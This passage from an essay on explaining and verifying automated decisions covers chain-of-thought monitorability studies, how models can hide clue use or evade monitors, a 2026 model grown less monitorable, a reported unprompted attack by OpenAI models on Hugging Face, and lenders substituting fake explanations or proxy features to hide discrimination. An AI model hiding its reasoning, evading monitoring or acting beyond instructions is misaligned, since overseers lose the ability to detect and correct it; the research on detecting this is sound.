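A less exotic problem is that readers may understand every sentence and still not know which ones mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this by making a model continue many times from the same point in its reasoning. The importance of a step is how much it changes the chance of ending in the answer the model originally gave:

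importance of a step = P(same answer | text including the step) − P(same answer | text before the step)

In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake. The first time, this had no effect on the probability. The second time, the model found a sign error and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%. Other language models that read such texts identified the important steps better than a simple baseline, but far less well than the measurements would have allowed. On easier sets of problems, fewer responses contained any important step.

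This measure can miss necessary steps. If the model always gets the balance for month 100 right, writing it down doesn't change the probability of the final answer, because the model would have written the same number in every continuation. The final answer still depends on that number. So a low score doesn't show that the model could have skipped the step, though it does show that a reader can't identify the decisive sentence from its wording alone.

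### Monitorability instead of faithfulness

Many defenders of chain of thought now ask for monitorability rather than a complete and accurate account. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures two aspects of it, legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer).

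Suppose a model subtracts 20 points from a score for one postcode. Its reasoning includes the postcode lookup and the subtraction, but no statement that the model is penalising the postcode. This is an incomplete account of the model's reasons, but it is enough for a regulator who wants to know whether there is a concealed rule.

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, examined this weaker goal in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). Its experiment built on earlier tests in which researchers gave a model a hard question and a clue to the answer, then checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the clue. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can omit the clue without being unfaithful. The earlier tests used multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right by luck. When METR ran Claude Sonnet 3.7 twice on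 such questions without any clue, the model got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time.

METR used 199 difficult maths problems with whole-number answers and, for each model, dropped every problem the model solved in any of ten attempts without a clue. If the model solved a remaining problem when given a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue. METR wrote 131 clues, ranging from a plain statement of the answer to puzzles hidden in emails or computer code. It measured each clue's difficulty by making the model answer without any written reasoning. If the model gave the clue's answer a probability of 1% or less, METR counted the clue as requiring a chain of thought.

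Models often didn't mention that they were using a clue, even a complicated one. But when METR also accepted reasoning that showed every major step of working out the clue, it found only three plausible failures among 21,272 runs with clues that required a chain of thought. Even in those three, the model may have simply solved the problem without the clue.

METR then gave the problem, the reasoning and the answer to another model, OpenAI's o3, without revealing whether there had been a clue. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. It still identified about 99% of the runs that used a clue when the clue was so easy that the original model needed no written reasoning.

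Those rates would still produce many false alarms if misbehaviour were rare. If one run in a thousand used a clue, then among 100,000 runs the detector would catch 99 of the 100 that used one and wrongly flag about 3,800 others. Only one alarm in 39 would be genuine. That may be accurate enough for choosing cases for human review, but not for accusing anybody.

The setting was also artificial. METR had to instruct the models to use the clues, because they usually ignored them, and it compared runs with quite different prompts. Specialists spent 119 hours trying to get the models to hide their use of the clues. They made the reasoning less informative on easy clues but not on hard ones, and the detector still caught the models using the clues. METR doesn't take this as proof that the models couldn't hide it, since it tried only prompting. It also warns that simple behaviour, such as taking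 a protected characteristic into account when reviewing a CV, may leave no trace in the text.

### Training models to report on their decisions

If a model doesn't need to write its reasons down, perhaps it can learn to report them when asked. Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Self-Interpretability*. They trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to choose which flat, loan or holiday to take, among other decisions. For each kind of choice, they randomly generated weights for the attributes, such as how much natural light matters relative to quiet surroundings. They trained the models on examples of choices that fitted these weights, but never gave the models the weights.

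The researchers then asked the models how much each attribute counted and compared the replies with the weights they estimated from the models' choices. The reports were fairly accurate. Further training on correct reports improved their accuracy, and the improvement carried over to other kinds of choice, including some where the researchers had not trained the models to have any particular preferences.

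In the lender's case, a successful report would be that a thousand euros of debt counts against an applicant twice as much as a thousand euros of income counts in her favour. The broker could use this to predict decisions, but could also learn it by varying the inputs, which is essentially how Plunkett and colleagues checked the reports. A model can also describe its usual weights correctly but give the wrong reason for refusing a particular applicant.

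In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about what patterns in their activations represent, how changing some activations would affect the output, and which parts of the input influenced an answer. After training on tens of thousands of examples, the models could answer some new questions of these kinds. A model also generally explained its own computation better than a different model with the same training explained it, even when the other model was more capable. This suggests that a model's explanations of itself use information from its own internals and are not just good guesses about how such models behave.

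But the correct answers for training came from existing interpretability methods. Someone had to look inside the model first to answer the questions about activations, and any mistakes in those methods could pass into the reports. Training could also teach a model to explain itself falsely, so an outsider would need to know how the company had trained it. Self-reports of this kind don't yet replace interpretation, but they might reduce the work involved, since people could ask the model later questions in words.

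### What training must not reward

Defenders mainly insist that companies should not reward reasoning for looking good. If a company penalises every chain of thought that mentions an applicant's postcode, the model can avoid the penalty by no longer using the postcode or by using it without writing it down. Both get the same reward, so the training gives no reason to expect that the model will stop using the postcode.

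Korbak and colleagues point out that the pressure can also be indirect. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to please people may change the reasoning too. Raters who can see the reasoning may prefer answers whose reasoning looks respectable. Even training that rewards only correct answers is risky, because it doesn't require the reasoning to stay readable, and earlier models sometimes drifted away from normal English. Korbak and colleagues want developers to measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider them before training or releasing a model.

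They do not want an absolute ban on grading the reasoning, since in some cases it might make a model much safer. They also decline to recommend that companies show the reasoning to users. Users could spot problems in it, but companies would then have a reason to train it to look safe and to avoid legal trouble. This is a problem for using chains of thought to explain refusals to applicants, because the text is better evidence when nobody has shaped it for its readers, and a lender that had to send it to every applicant would want to shape it.

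Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a reward that doesn't depend on how the reasoning looks. They and their colleagues reward reasoning that is informative about the model's own output, in the sense of mutual information:

information = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty about the output after reading the reasoning

If a lender approves half of all applicants, there is one bit of uncertainty about each decision. Reasoning that always lets the reader predict the decision provides the whole bit, while a paragraph that is the same for every applicant provides none. Bakker and Anwar report better monitorability in three models after researchers had deliberately made their reasoning less informative. But reasoning can be informative in this sense and still be false. If the model wrote "too short a time with her employer" in every refusal and in no approval,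 the reader could predict each decision perfectly even if the model never used that reason.

### The most advanced models in 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI still saw its models' poor control over their own reasoning text as a reassuring sign for monitoring, in its post *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. In July, several of OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford told Kahn (2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …*) that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could piece together what had happened.

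By September, OpenAI had a new model, GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests where OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. The system card, a longer safety document, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides coded messages in ordinary-looking text. It also rates Astra as better aligned than Sol overall, though a model that misbehaves less often can still be harder to catch when it does.

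Astra's design also weakens a premise of the necessity argument. According to Kahn, part of the network feeds its output back into itself several times before the model writes a token. If 20 of the 100 layers in the earlier example ran five times each, one pass would contain 80 + 5 × 20 = 180 steps. The model could then work out the balance after 240 months with only one written result instead of two. Computation per token is still limited, but the limit is higher, so more of the reasoning can stay out of the text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied to critics that the company had limited its use of this technique to keep the reasoning legible. He expected monitoring to become harder even without such changes.

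In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Pachocki and colleagues say they expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. One reason is that models that predict text better after their initial training can also solve more without written reasoning. Another is that reinforcement learning can give models more control over what they write. The researchers caution that these abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability.

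Testing by the British institute supports the same conclusion. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. They also measured how well Astra solves maths problems without written working. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), it could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for earlier models. This matters for the necessity argument because some of the clues that required a chain of thought in METR's 2025 experiment might no longer require one. OpenAI still monitors Astra's reasoning, but it concludes from its own results that auditors need techniques beyond reading it.

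## The case for verifying the decision process

When a lender refuses an applicant, any counterfactual, set of attributions or page of the model's reasoning she receives usually comes from the lender itself. Some researchers think that she, or a regulator acting for her, should instead ask for proof of which data the lender used, which model it ran and who approved the result. Other people can check these facts, but an account of why the model refused her may be convincing without being true.

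Joshua Kroll and colleagues made an influential version of this argument in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). They wanted organisations to be able to prove that they had fixed their rules in advance and applied the same rules to everybody, a property called procedural regularity. They argued that publishing the source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient for this. People can't always tell what a program will do by reading it, and they can't tell from the published code whether the organisation runs that program.

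### Trust and verification

A person can trust a system for good or bad reasons. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi and Miller (2020) say that a person trusts an AI system if they believe it will keep to some contract and they stand to lose if it doesn't. The contract may be informal, for example that a lender's model will not penalise people for their postcode. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep to it. Trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that making the system less trustworthy would also lower the trust.

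They illustrate this with a user who trusts a model because its interface looks good. Companies with large budgets tend to have both good interfaces and good models, so the user may often be right. But if someone secretly damaged the model, the interface would look the same and the user would trust it as much as before. The trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the model is excellent. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) applies the same distinction to distrust. An applicant who assumes that every automated refusal is crooked has unwarranted distrust.

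Verification means checking a claim against evidence that doesn't depend on trusting whoever makes it. If the lender claims that the applicant owes €12,000, she can compare that with her bank statements. A wrong figure wouldn't match them, so a match gives her a good reason to trust the figure.

An explanation can also produce warranted trust. Jacovi and Miller require that the user understands the model's true reasoning and that this reasoning matches the user's idea of how such a decision should be made. A made-up explanation can easily match that idea, so the user would need other evidence to know whether the explanation describes the model's true reasoning.

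### What explanations do to trust

ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes an experiment with 859 British adults that researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin reported in November 2026. Participants imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another received an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received none.

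On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and emotional confidence in it rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it reached its recommendation. The researchers attribute much of the effect to people feeling that the court treated them with respect.

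They present this as good news for courts, and it may be, if the rulings are sound. But the reported comparison is only between people with and without explanations, so it doesn't show whether the effect depends on the ruling being right. If explanations had the same effect on people whose rulings were wrong, they would discourage the appeals that could correct those rulings.

To find out how much of people's trust in a system is warranted, Jacovi and Miller suggest measuring that trust, changing how trustworthy the system really is, for instance by damaging it, and measuring the trust again. The more the trust changes, the more of it was warranted. In the court experiment, researchers could have given half the participants a ruling based on somebody else's criminal record. If an explanation raised their trust by the same 1.4 points, that increase would have nothing to do with the quality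 of the ruling.

Experiments that did vary the quality of the output give some reason to worry. In one, explanations made little difference when the system's output was accurate, but made people stay closer to the output when it was inaccurate. Jacovi and Miller also cite a case where an interface made doctors more confident in a tool without making them significantly more accurate, and an experiment where even data scientists came to trust models without good reason.

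The Dublin participants only imagined the ruling and said what they would do about it, so they faced no risk and, by Jacovi and Miller's definition, were not trusting anything. Still, the direction of the effect fits earlier work. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people saw AI judges as less fair than human ones, and that making the AI's decisions easier to interpret narrowed the gap. People who feel fairly treated may have been treated fairly, but an organisation that wants fewer complaints has a reason to offer explanations whether or not its decisions are good.

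### Why a company's explanation can't vouch for itself

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare such an organisation to a bouncer who turns people away from a club because of their skin colour but tells them it is because of their shoes. Someone he turns away can't tell from that one conversation that he is lying.

A company can do the same thing automatically. Suppose the lender secretly applies the 20-point postcode penalty from the earlier example. An applicant from the penalised postcode has an income of 50 and a debt of 15. Her score would be 50 − 30 = 20, above the 10 she needs, but the penalty reduces it to 0 and the lender refuses her. The software then searches for another model that ignores postcodes and also refuses her. A rule that income must be at least four times debt works, because four times 15 is 60 and her income is only 50. The lender gives her that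 rule as the explanation instead of the one it used.

The explanation passes every check she can make. It mentions her real income and debt, contains nothing illegal, and leads to the decision she received. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a lender can always find such a substitute. For a yes-or-no decision, exactly half of all possible models that ignore the forbidden features give the required answer in her case, since each model that outputs yes for her can be paired with one that outputs no. They also describe a version for decision trees, which are models that use a series of questions to reach a decision. The program copies the tree, deletes every question about a forbidden feature and keeps the branch that the applicant would have followed, which leaves an explanation that shows no sign of the discrimination.

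Two applicants can expose the lie by comparing their decisions. Someone in another postcode with the same income of 50 and debt of 15 gets the loan, although the supposed rule would have refused him too. Le Merrer and Trédan use the term "incoherent pair" for two cases that agree on every permitted feature but get different decisions. Every model that uses a forbidden feature has at least one such pair, and finding one is enough to prove that it does.

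A user may need many tests to find two profiles that differ only in forbidden features but get different decisions. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on a public dataset of 1,000 German bank customers, and treated four features as forbidden (employment, age, sex and marital status combined, and being a foreigner). They took 50 customers and gave each of them the forbidden features of the other 49 in turn. Swapping sex and marital status changed 0.27% of the decisions, and swapping all four features at once changed 4.25%. They calculate that to be 99% sure of catching such a network, a user would have to test 160 pairs when swapping all four features and 2,555 when swapping only sex and marital status. If every test is an independent draw, the numbers fall to roughly 110 and 1,700. Either way, few applicants could run that many tests, and a company can block anyone who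 sends that many applications.

### How many decisions an audit needs

People could also pool their refusals and explanations, or give them to an auditor. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) worked out how much an auditor could learn from such a collection. They warn that companies can manipulate current explanation methods to produce the explanations they want.

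They treat an explanation as a simple rule together with the region of cases where it is supposed to hold. The lender might say that it refuses everyone with an income of at most 30 and a debt of at least 12. The auditor looks for other applicants in that region and counts how often the rule gets their decisions wrong. To find 50 such applicants, the auditor needs about 5,000 applicants in total if one in 100 falls in the region, and about 50 million if one in a million does.

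Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that no clever method gets around this. Let λ be the share of all cases covered by the explanation with the smallest region. Then, roughly,

number of cases needed ∝ 1/λ

With far fewer cases than this, every auditing method will misjudge some combination of model and explanations at least a third of the time. With enough cases, a simple method works. The auditor splits the cases into two groups and tests the explanations from one group on the decisions in the other.

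But λ can be tiny. In one of their examples, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the other on the inner and outer ones. A straight-line rule around a point on the outer sphere either gets at least a sixth of its region wrong or covers at most 3^(1−d) of all cases, where d is the number of features. With 10 features, that limit is one case in 19,683. With 24 features, as in the German bank data, it is one in 94 billion.

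Real loan data don't lie on nested spheres, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that auditors can check some rules for tables with few columns. Their auditor also can't choose which cases to examine. A regulator who can submit invented applications could put all of them inside the region and test the rule much faster, provided the lender doesn't recognise them as tests. A group of refused applicants can't do that. The result doesn't cover SHAP because SHAP's contributions don't come with a clear region or rule, and for the same reason the auditor can't test them in this way.

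Even an explanation that passes an audit may mislead people in some other way. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that an auditor needs more access to the model, perhaps including its parameters or training data.

### Records of data, models and people

Some disputes can be resolved without explaining the model. Suppose the lender keeps a record of the first applicant's refusal. According to the record, a credit bureau supplied the debt figure of 12 on 3 March, version 4 of the formula produced a score of 6, the threshold was 10, and an employee confirmed the refusal two days later. The applicant sees that the bureau counted a loan of €3,000 that she had already repaid. The lender reruns version 4 with a debt of 9, gets a score of 12 and approves her.

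*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) proposes records of this kind for systems that also look up information and take actions. Its "decision–action lineage" follows a case from the source data through retrieval, inference, recommendation and decision to the action and its effects. When one AI agent hands work to another, the handover gets its own entry. The lineage must separate recommendations from decisions, which matters when a lender claims that a person made the final choice. That claim is hard to believe if the recorded times show that the employee confirmed 400 refusals in an hour.

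A lender could rewrite its records after a complaint. To guard against this, it can compute a hash of each entry, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the entry. Each new entry includes the previous entry's fingerprint, so changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint. If the lender sends the latest fingerprint to a regulator every evening, the regulator can detect later changes to the records. The lender could still record something false to begin with, so an auditor has to compare some entries with outside evidence, such as the credit bureau's files.

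The necessary records are often missing or belong to somebody else. Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that a decision usually comes from a chain of models, data sources, software services and people in different organisations. The lender may have bought its scoring software from one firm, and that software may send letters to a language model run by another. Companies often log what they send to an AI service and what comes back, but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents or the thresholds applied afterwards.

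The supplier may then update the model. If the applicant complains in autumn about a refusal in spring, nobody may be able to identify the configuration that produced the decision, let alone run it again. The lender may have to answer for the decision even though its suppliers hold most of the evidence. Contracts could require each firm to keep its part of the record and produce it on request, but the applicant has no contract with any of the suppliers.

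### Changing one input at random

Outsiders can test some claims about data without relying on anyone's records. If the lender says that postcodes don't matter, a regulator with query access can change them and see what happens. Anupam Datta, Shayak Sen and Yair Zick turned this idea into a measure in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (2016). In its simplest form,

influence of an input = P(the decision changes when a random draw replaces that input)

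The random value comes from the population of applicants, and everything else about the applicant stays the same.

Of 1,000 applicants, 100 live in the penalised postcode. Half of the people inside the postcode and half of those outside it have scores between 10 and 30 before the penalty, so the penalty decides whether they get the loan. The regulator replaces each applicant's postcode with one drawn at random from all 1,000. Of the 900 people outside the penalised postcode, about 90 are assigned to it, and 45 of them lose their loans. Of the 100 people inside it, about 90 are assigned to other postcodes, and 45 of them gain loans. The change affects 90 of the 1,000 decisions, so the influence of the postcode is 9%.

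The same test gives zero for a feature that the lender ignores, such as car ownership, even if it is correlated with the decision. Datta, Sen and Zick give the example of a removal company whose hiring software receives each applicant's gender and ability to lift heavy weights. The two are correlated with each other and with being hired, but it matters legally which one the software uses.

A dishonest lender can exploit the fact that randomising one input leaves the others unchanged. Suppose everyone in the penalised postcode uses the same bank branch, and nobody else does. The lender removes the postcode from its formula and subtracts the 20 points from customers of that branch instead. Every real applicant gets the same decision as before. But when the regulator randomises the postcode, each applicant's branch stays the same, so no decisions change and the postcode's measured influence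 is 0%.

If the software subtracts the points when either the postcode or the branch matches, randomising the postcode changes 45 decisions, and the measured influence is 4.5%. People reassigned to the matching postcode still lose their loans, but those reassigned from it don't gain loans, because their branch still triggers the subtraction.

The regulator can recover the 9% by randomising both features together, giving each person the postcode and branch of one other applicant. Datta, Sen and Zick provide measures for such groups of inputs and use the Shapley formula to average an input's influence over many groups. But the regulator first has to suspect the branch. A model with 24 features has more than 16 million possible groups, and a letter or a CV may contain hundreds of hints about where someone lives.

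Tests can also easily miss small effects. If a test of 1,000 randomly chosen applicants changes no decisions, the true share of decisions that would change could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. For a lender with a million applicants, that would be 3,000 people.

### Experiments on systems that keep changing

The test is harder to run on an advertising network, where outsiders can't see or set most of the inputs and the system changes from one minute to the next. Michael Tschantz and colleagues addressed this problem in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2015). Computer security researchers already used the term "noninterference" to mean that a secret input has no effect on what an observer sees. Tschantz and colleagues showed that testing for such an effect means testing for causation, so outsiders can use randomised experiments, as medical researchers do.

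An experimenter might create eight fresh browser profiles and randomly set four to female and four to male. All eight visit the same pages, and the experimenter counts how often each one sees a certain advertisement. Suppose every male profile sees it more often than any female one. There are 70 ways to pick four profiles out of eight, and only one puts the four highest counts in the male group. If gender had no effect, a result this extreme would occur by chance once in 70 times, or 1.4% of the time. This calculation, called a permutation test, requires no assumptions about how the network chooses advertisements.

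Amit Datta, Tschantz and Anupam Datta used such experiments on Google's advertisements in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2015). Google showed a coaching service's advertisements for highly paid jobs 1,852 times to simulated male users and 318 times to simulated female users. In another experiment, visits to websites about substance abuse changed the advertisements that users saw but not the page where Google showed what it had inferred about them, so anyone who relied on that page for an explanation would have missed the effect.

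The experimenters couldn't tell who was responsible for the difference between the ads shown to men and women. Google's software might have produced it, the advertiser might have asked for it, or other advertisers might have paid more to reach women. Finding out which would have required records from the firms involved.

### Sealed models and cryptographic proofs

A regulator who tests a lender's model on Monday can't be sure the lender still uses it on Tuesday. Publishing the model would help, but the lender may want to keep it secret from competitors and applicants who would game it. Kroll and colleagues proposed that organisations use cryptography to prove they used the model they claim to use, without publishing it.

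First, the lender commits to its model. It computes

C = hash(model, random number)

and publishes the fingerprint C before it takes any applications. This works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can read the model from C, and the lender can't later produce a different model with the same fingerprint. The random number is there because the lender's formula is so simple. Without it, a competitor could compute the fingerprints of all plausible formulas and see which one matched.

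For each decision, the lender then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that a statement is true that reveals nothing else. This one proves that the lender knows a model and a random number that together give the fingerprint C, and that this model turns the applicant's data into the decision she received. She can check the proof without seeing the model. If the lender had used another model for her, it would find it practically impossible to produce a valid proof.

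To build one, the lender writes the computation as a long list of small equations. For the first applicant, these include a = 2 × 12 and s = 30 − a, followed by a check that s is below 10. The lender fills in all the intermediate values and encodes them in polynomials so that the equations hold only if certain polynomials are equal. Two different polynomials of degree n can agree at no more than n points. So the checker picks a random point from a set vastly larger than n, and if the two sides match there, they are almost certainly the same everywhere. The checker can therefore almost always catch even a single false step by looking at only a few values.

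Neural networks consist mostly of multiplications and additions, which suit this method. Other steps, such as passing on a total only when it is positive, take more equations. The prover also usually has to scale the weights and round them to whole numbers, so the proof applies to the rounded network.

Proving a model's run used to take too much computation for anything but small models. In 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang presented zkLLM, which could prove a complete run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. In 2025, Wenjie Qu and colleagues reported that their system zkGPT could prove a run of GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, in under 25 seconds. Fifteen minutes is acceptable for checking a disputed loan decision, but too long for every message that a company sends to a language model.

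A lender wouldn't have to prove every decision, though. It could commit to all of them, and the regulator could then choose 100 at random and demand proofs. If the lender had used an unapproved model in 5% of cases, the chance that all 100 proofs would succeed is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

Proofs can also cover explanations. Le Merrer and Trédan called for some form of provable explanation but did not supply one. Chhavi Yadav and colleagues built one in *ExpProof* (2025), which lets a company prove that it computed a LIME explanation correctly from the model it had committed to. The lender could then no longer invent a harmless substitute for each applicant. But a correctly computed LIME explanation still has all of LIME's weaknesses.

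### A proven decision can still be a bad one

Suppose the lender commits to the formula with the postcode penalty, applies it to everyone, and gives a valid proof that each refusal followed it. The applicant from the penalised postcode knows for certain that the lender treated her according to its rules, but not what those rules are, because the zero-knowledge proof was designed to keep them secret.

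A regulator could ask for more, such as a proof that no applicant's decision would change if only the postcode did. The lender can pass that test by penalising applicants for their bank branch, which can stand in for postcode. Somebody has to state precisely what a fair model must not do before anyone can prove that a model doesn't do it, and that statement is usually missing when the rules are concealed.

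Records of training data have a similar limit. They might show that a lender trained its model on 50,000 past loans, including one on which the applicant's brother defaulted, but not whether that loan affected her score. The lender could find out by retraining the model without it and comparing the results, but retraining a large model takes a lot of computation, and removing one loan at a time can miss an effect that many similar loans produce together. Likewise, a complete list of the CVs that Amazon used would not have revealed its model's bias against women.

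Verification also does little to help someone act on a decision or predict the next one. The applicant can hold a valid proof of the decision to refuse her and still not know whether to pay off her debt or look for a better-paid job, and the broker can't use the proof to advise a client. Verification helps most when the dispute is about facts, such as a wrong debt figure, a model that nobody approved or an employee who never looked at the file. If the dispute is about whether there was a good reason for the decision, someone still has to find out what the reason was.

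## The case for requiring an account of the internal computation

If records and proofs can't show why a model refused someone, it may be possible to find the reason in its computation. One proposal is to use only models that people can read, at least where a wrong decision does serious harm. The other is to keep the opaque models and work out what they have learned.

### Using a model that people can read

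*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) defends the first proposal. Rudin describes the usual post-hoc explanation as a second model that imitates the one making the decisions. If the imitation were perfect, the organisation could replace the original with it. An imperfect imitation misdescribes some cases. One that agrees with the original on 90% of applicants is wrong about one in ten, and an applicant can't tell whether she is one of them.

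A model that accurately imitates another model's decisions may still misrepresent the reasons for them. COMPAS is commercial software that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores. That model depended on race, so ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin thinks this didn't follow, because COMPAS does not seem to be linear, and age and criminal history are correlated with race. A linear imitation could therefore give race some weight even if COMPAS never used it. She would rather call such models "summaries of predictions".

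This argument doesn't apply to counterfactuals, since "a debt of 10 would have been enough" can be exactly true without imitating the lender's whole model. Rudin objects to counterfactuals partly because people often have to combine a model's output with facts that the model lacks. COMPAS doesn't include the seriousness of the current charge, and judges are supposed to allow for that themselves. A judge who could read the model would see that it leaves this out and how much each other factor counts. A counterfactual that gives the smallest change that would alter one defendant's score doesn't show the judge this.

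Rudin's alternative for this task is a list of three rules that predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three earlier offences. An algorithm called CORELS learned the rules from records in Broward County, Florida, and she reports that they are about as accurate as COMPAS there.

Short rules also make it easier to challenge a decision. COMPAS uses more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks enter 1% of them wrongly, the chance of at least one mistake in a person's file is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. The three rules use only age, sex and number of earlier offences, so the chance falls to about 3%. The defendant can also check all three facts herself.

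Rudin suggests forbidding black-box models for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker rule would make organisations report how accurate readable models are on the same task. She doubts that companies will offer readable models without such a requirement, because few customers would pay for a model made of three short rules.

### The asthma rule

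The best-known case for readable models comes from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but another program, which learned readable rules from the same kind of data, had produced a rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

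Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the researchers asked the doctors about this rule. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics notice breathing trouble early, and hospitals treated them urgently, often in intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that applied the pattern without accounting for this care might have recommended sending them home.

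The neural network had almost certainly learned the same thing. The researchers knew ways to correct it for asthma, but they didn't know what else it had learned. For example, if pregnant women had also received especially good care, the network might recommend sending them home too. So the researchers decided not to use it on patients.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues applied a more accurate kind of readable model to one of the project's datasets, which had 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients. They trained the model on 9,847 of the patients and tested it on the rest. It has the form

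risk score = constant + sum of fⱼ(xⱼ) + sum of fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one fact, such as age, raises or lowers the risk. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of facts and can be drawn as a heat map. The pneumonia model consists entirely of 46 curves and 10 heat maps. These graphs showed the asthma pattern again. They also showed lower risks for patients with a history of chest pain, a pattern that the rule-learning program of the 1990s had not revealed.

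Someone can repair this model by setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Caruana warns against deleting asthma from the data before training. The data also include wheezing, for instance, and a model trained without the asthma data might lower the predicted risk for wheezing patients instead.

The graphs contained no information about intensive care, so the doctors had to supply the reason for the pattern. Whether the pattern is a mistake also depends on what the model is for. As Caruana points out, an insurer that wants to predict deaths under current treatment should keep the pattern.

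The researchers could also have found the asthma rule by querying the neural network. They could have changed asthma from "no" to "yes" in a patient's record and watched the predicted risk fall. They could have tested all 46 facts this way, and even all 1,035 pairs. But in a neural network the effect of asthma might depend on five other facts at once, and there are far too many such combinations to try. Someone who has looked at all of the readable model's 56 graphs has seen the whole model. This is a strong reason to prefer readable models for data that fit in a table, provided they are accurate enough.

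### When a simple model can't do the job

A list of rules can't read an applicant's letter. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) thinks Rudin wrote when organisations could still choose between a readable model and a black box. He thinks language models have removed that choice in many areas, and he proposes using a language model to read the text and a separate, readable model to make the decision.

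The second model would be a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which experts specify how the probability of each depends on others. For a benefit claim, the language model would extract the claimant's employment status, income, residency and contribution record from her letter. The Bayesian network would calculate whether she qualifies, and would send contradictory values back for another reading. She could then dispute a particular value or assumption.

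This design lets people inspect how the decision is made, but not how the language model interprets the text. If the model tends to interpret "between contracts" as "unemployed" for some names but not others, the Bayesian network will compute correctly from a biased input. Leonelli calls this translation from text to variables the most uncertain part of his design, which is still a proposal.

### Working out what an opaque model computes

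Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain the network itself. Barez and colleagues call an analysis mechanistic only if it examines something inside the model and establishes cause and effect by intervening there.

Suppose a language model assesses loan applications written as letters, and a researcher suspects that it penalises one postcode. She records the activations of two units in one layer. For letters from that postcode they average 3 and 5, and for other letters they average 1 and 1. The difference, (2, 4), is a direction in the space of activations that may be how the model represents the postcode. The same arithmetic applies to real layers, which have thousands of units.

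So far she has only a correlation, and the model may represent the postcode without using it for the decision. To find out, she takes a letter from outside the penalised postcode, adds 2 and 4 to the two activations while the model is running, then lets the later layers run. If her hypothesis is right, the probability of approval should fall about as much as it does when she changes the postcode in the letter. Subtracting the same numbers from the activations for a letter from the penalised postcode should raise the probability.

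She can then look for the earlier parts of the network that produce this direction and the later parts that respond to it, and test each with the same kind of intervention. The parts and connections that pass make up a circuit, a piece of the network that is supposed to carry out one behaviour. If she has identified the circuit correctly, it should still produce the behaviour when she disables the rest of the network.

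Kevin Wang and colleagues found a much-studied circuit of this kind in GPT-2 small. The model completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some of its components detect that "John" occurs twice, others suppress the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name.

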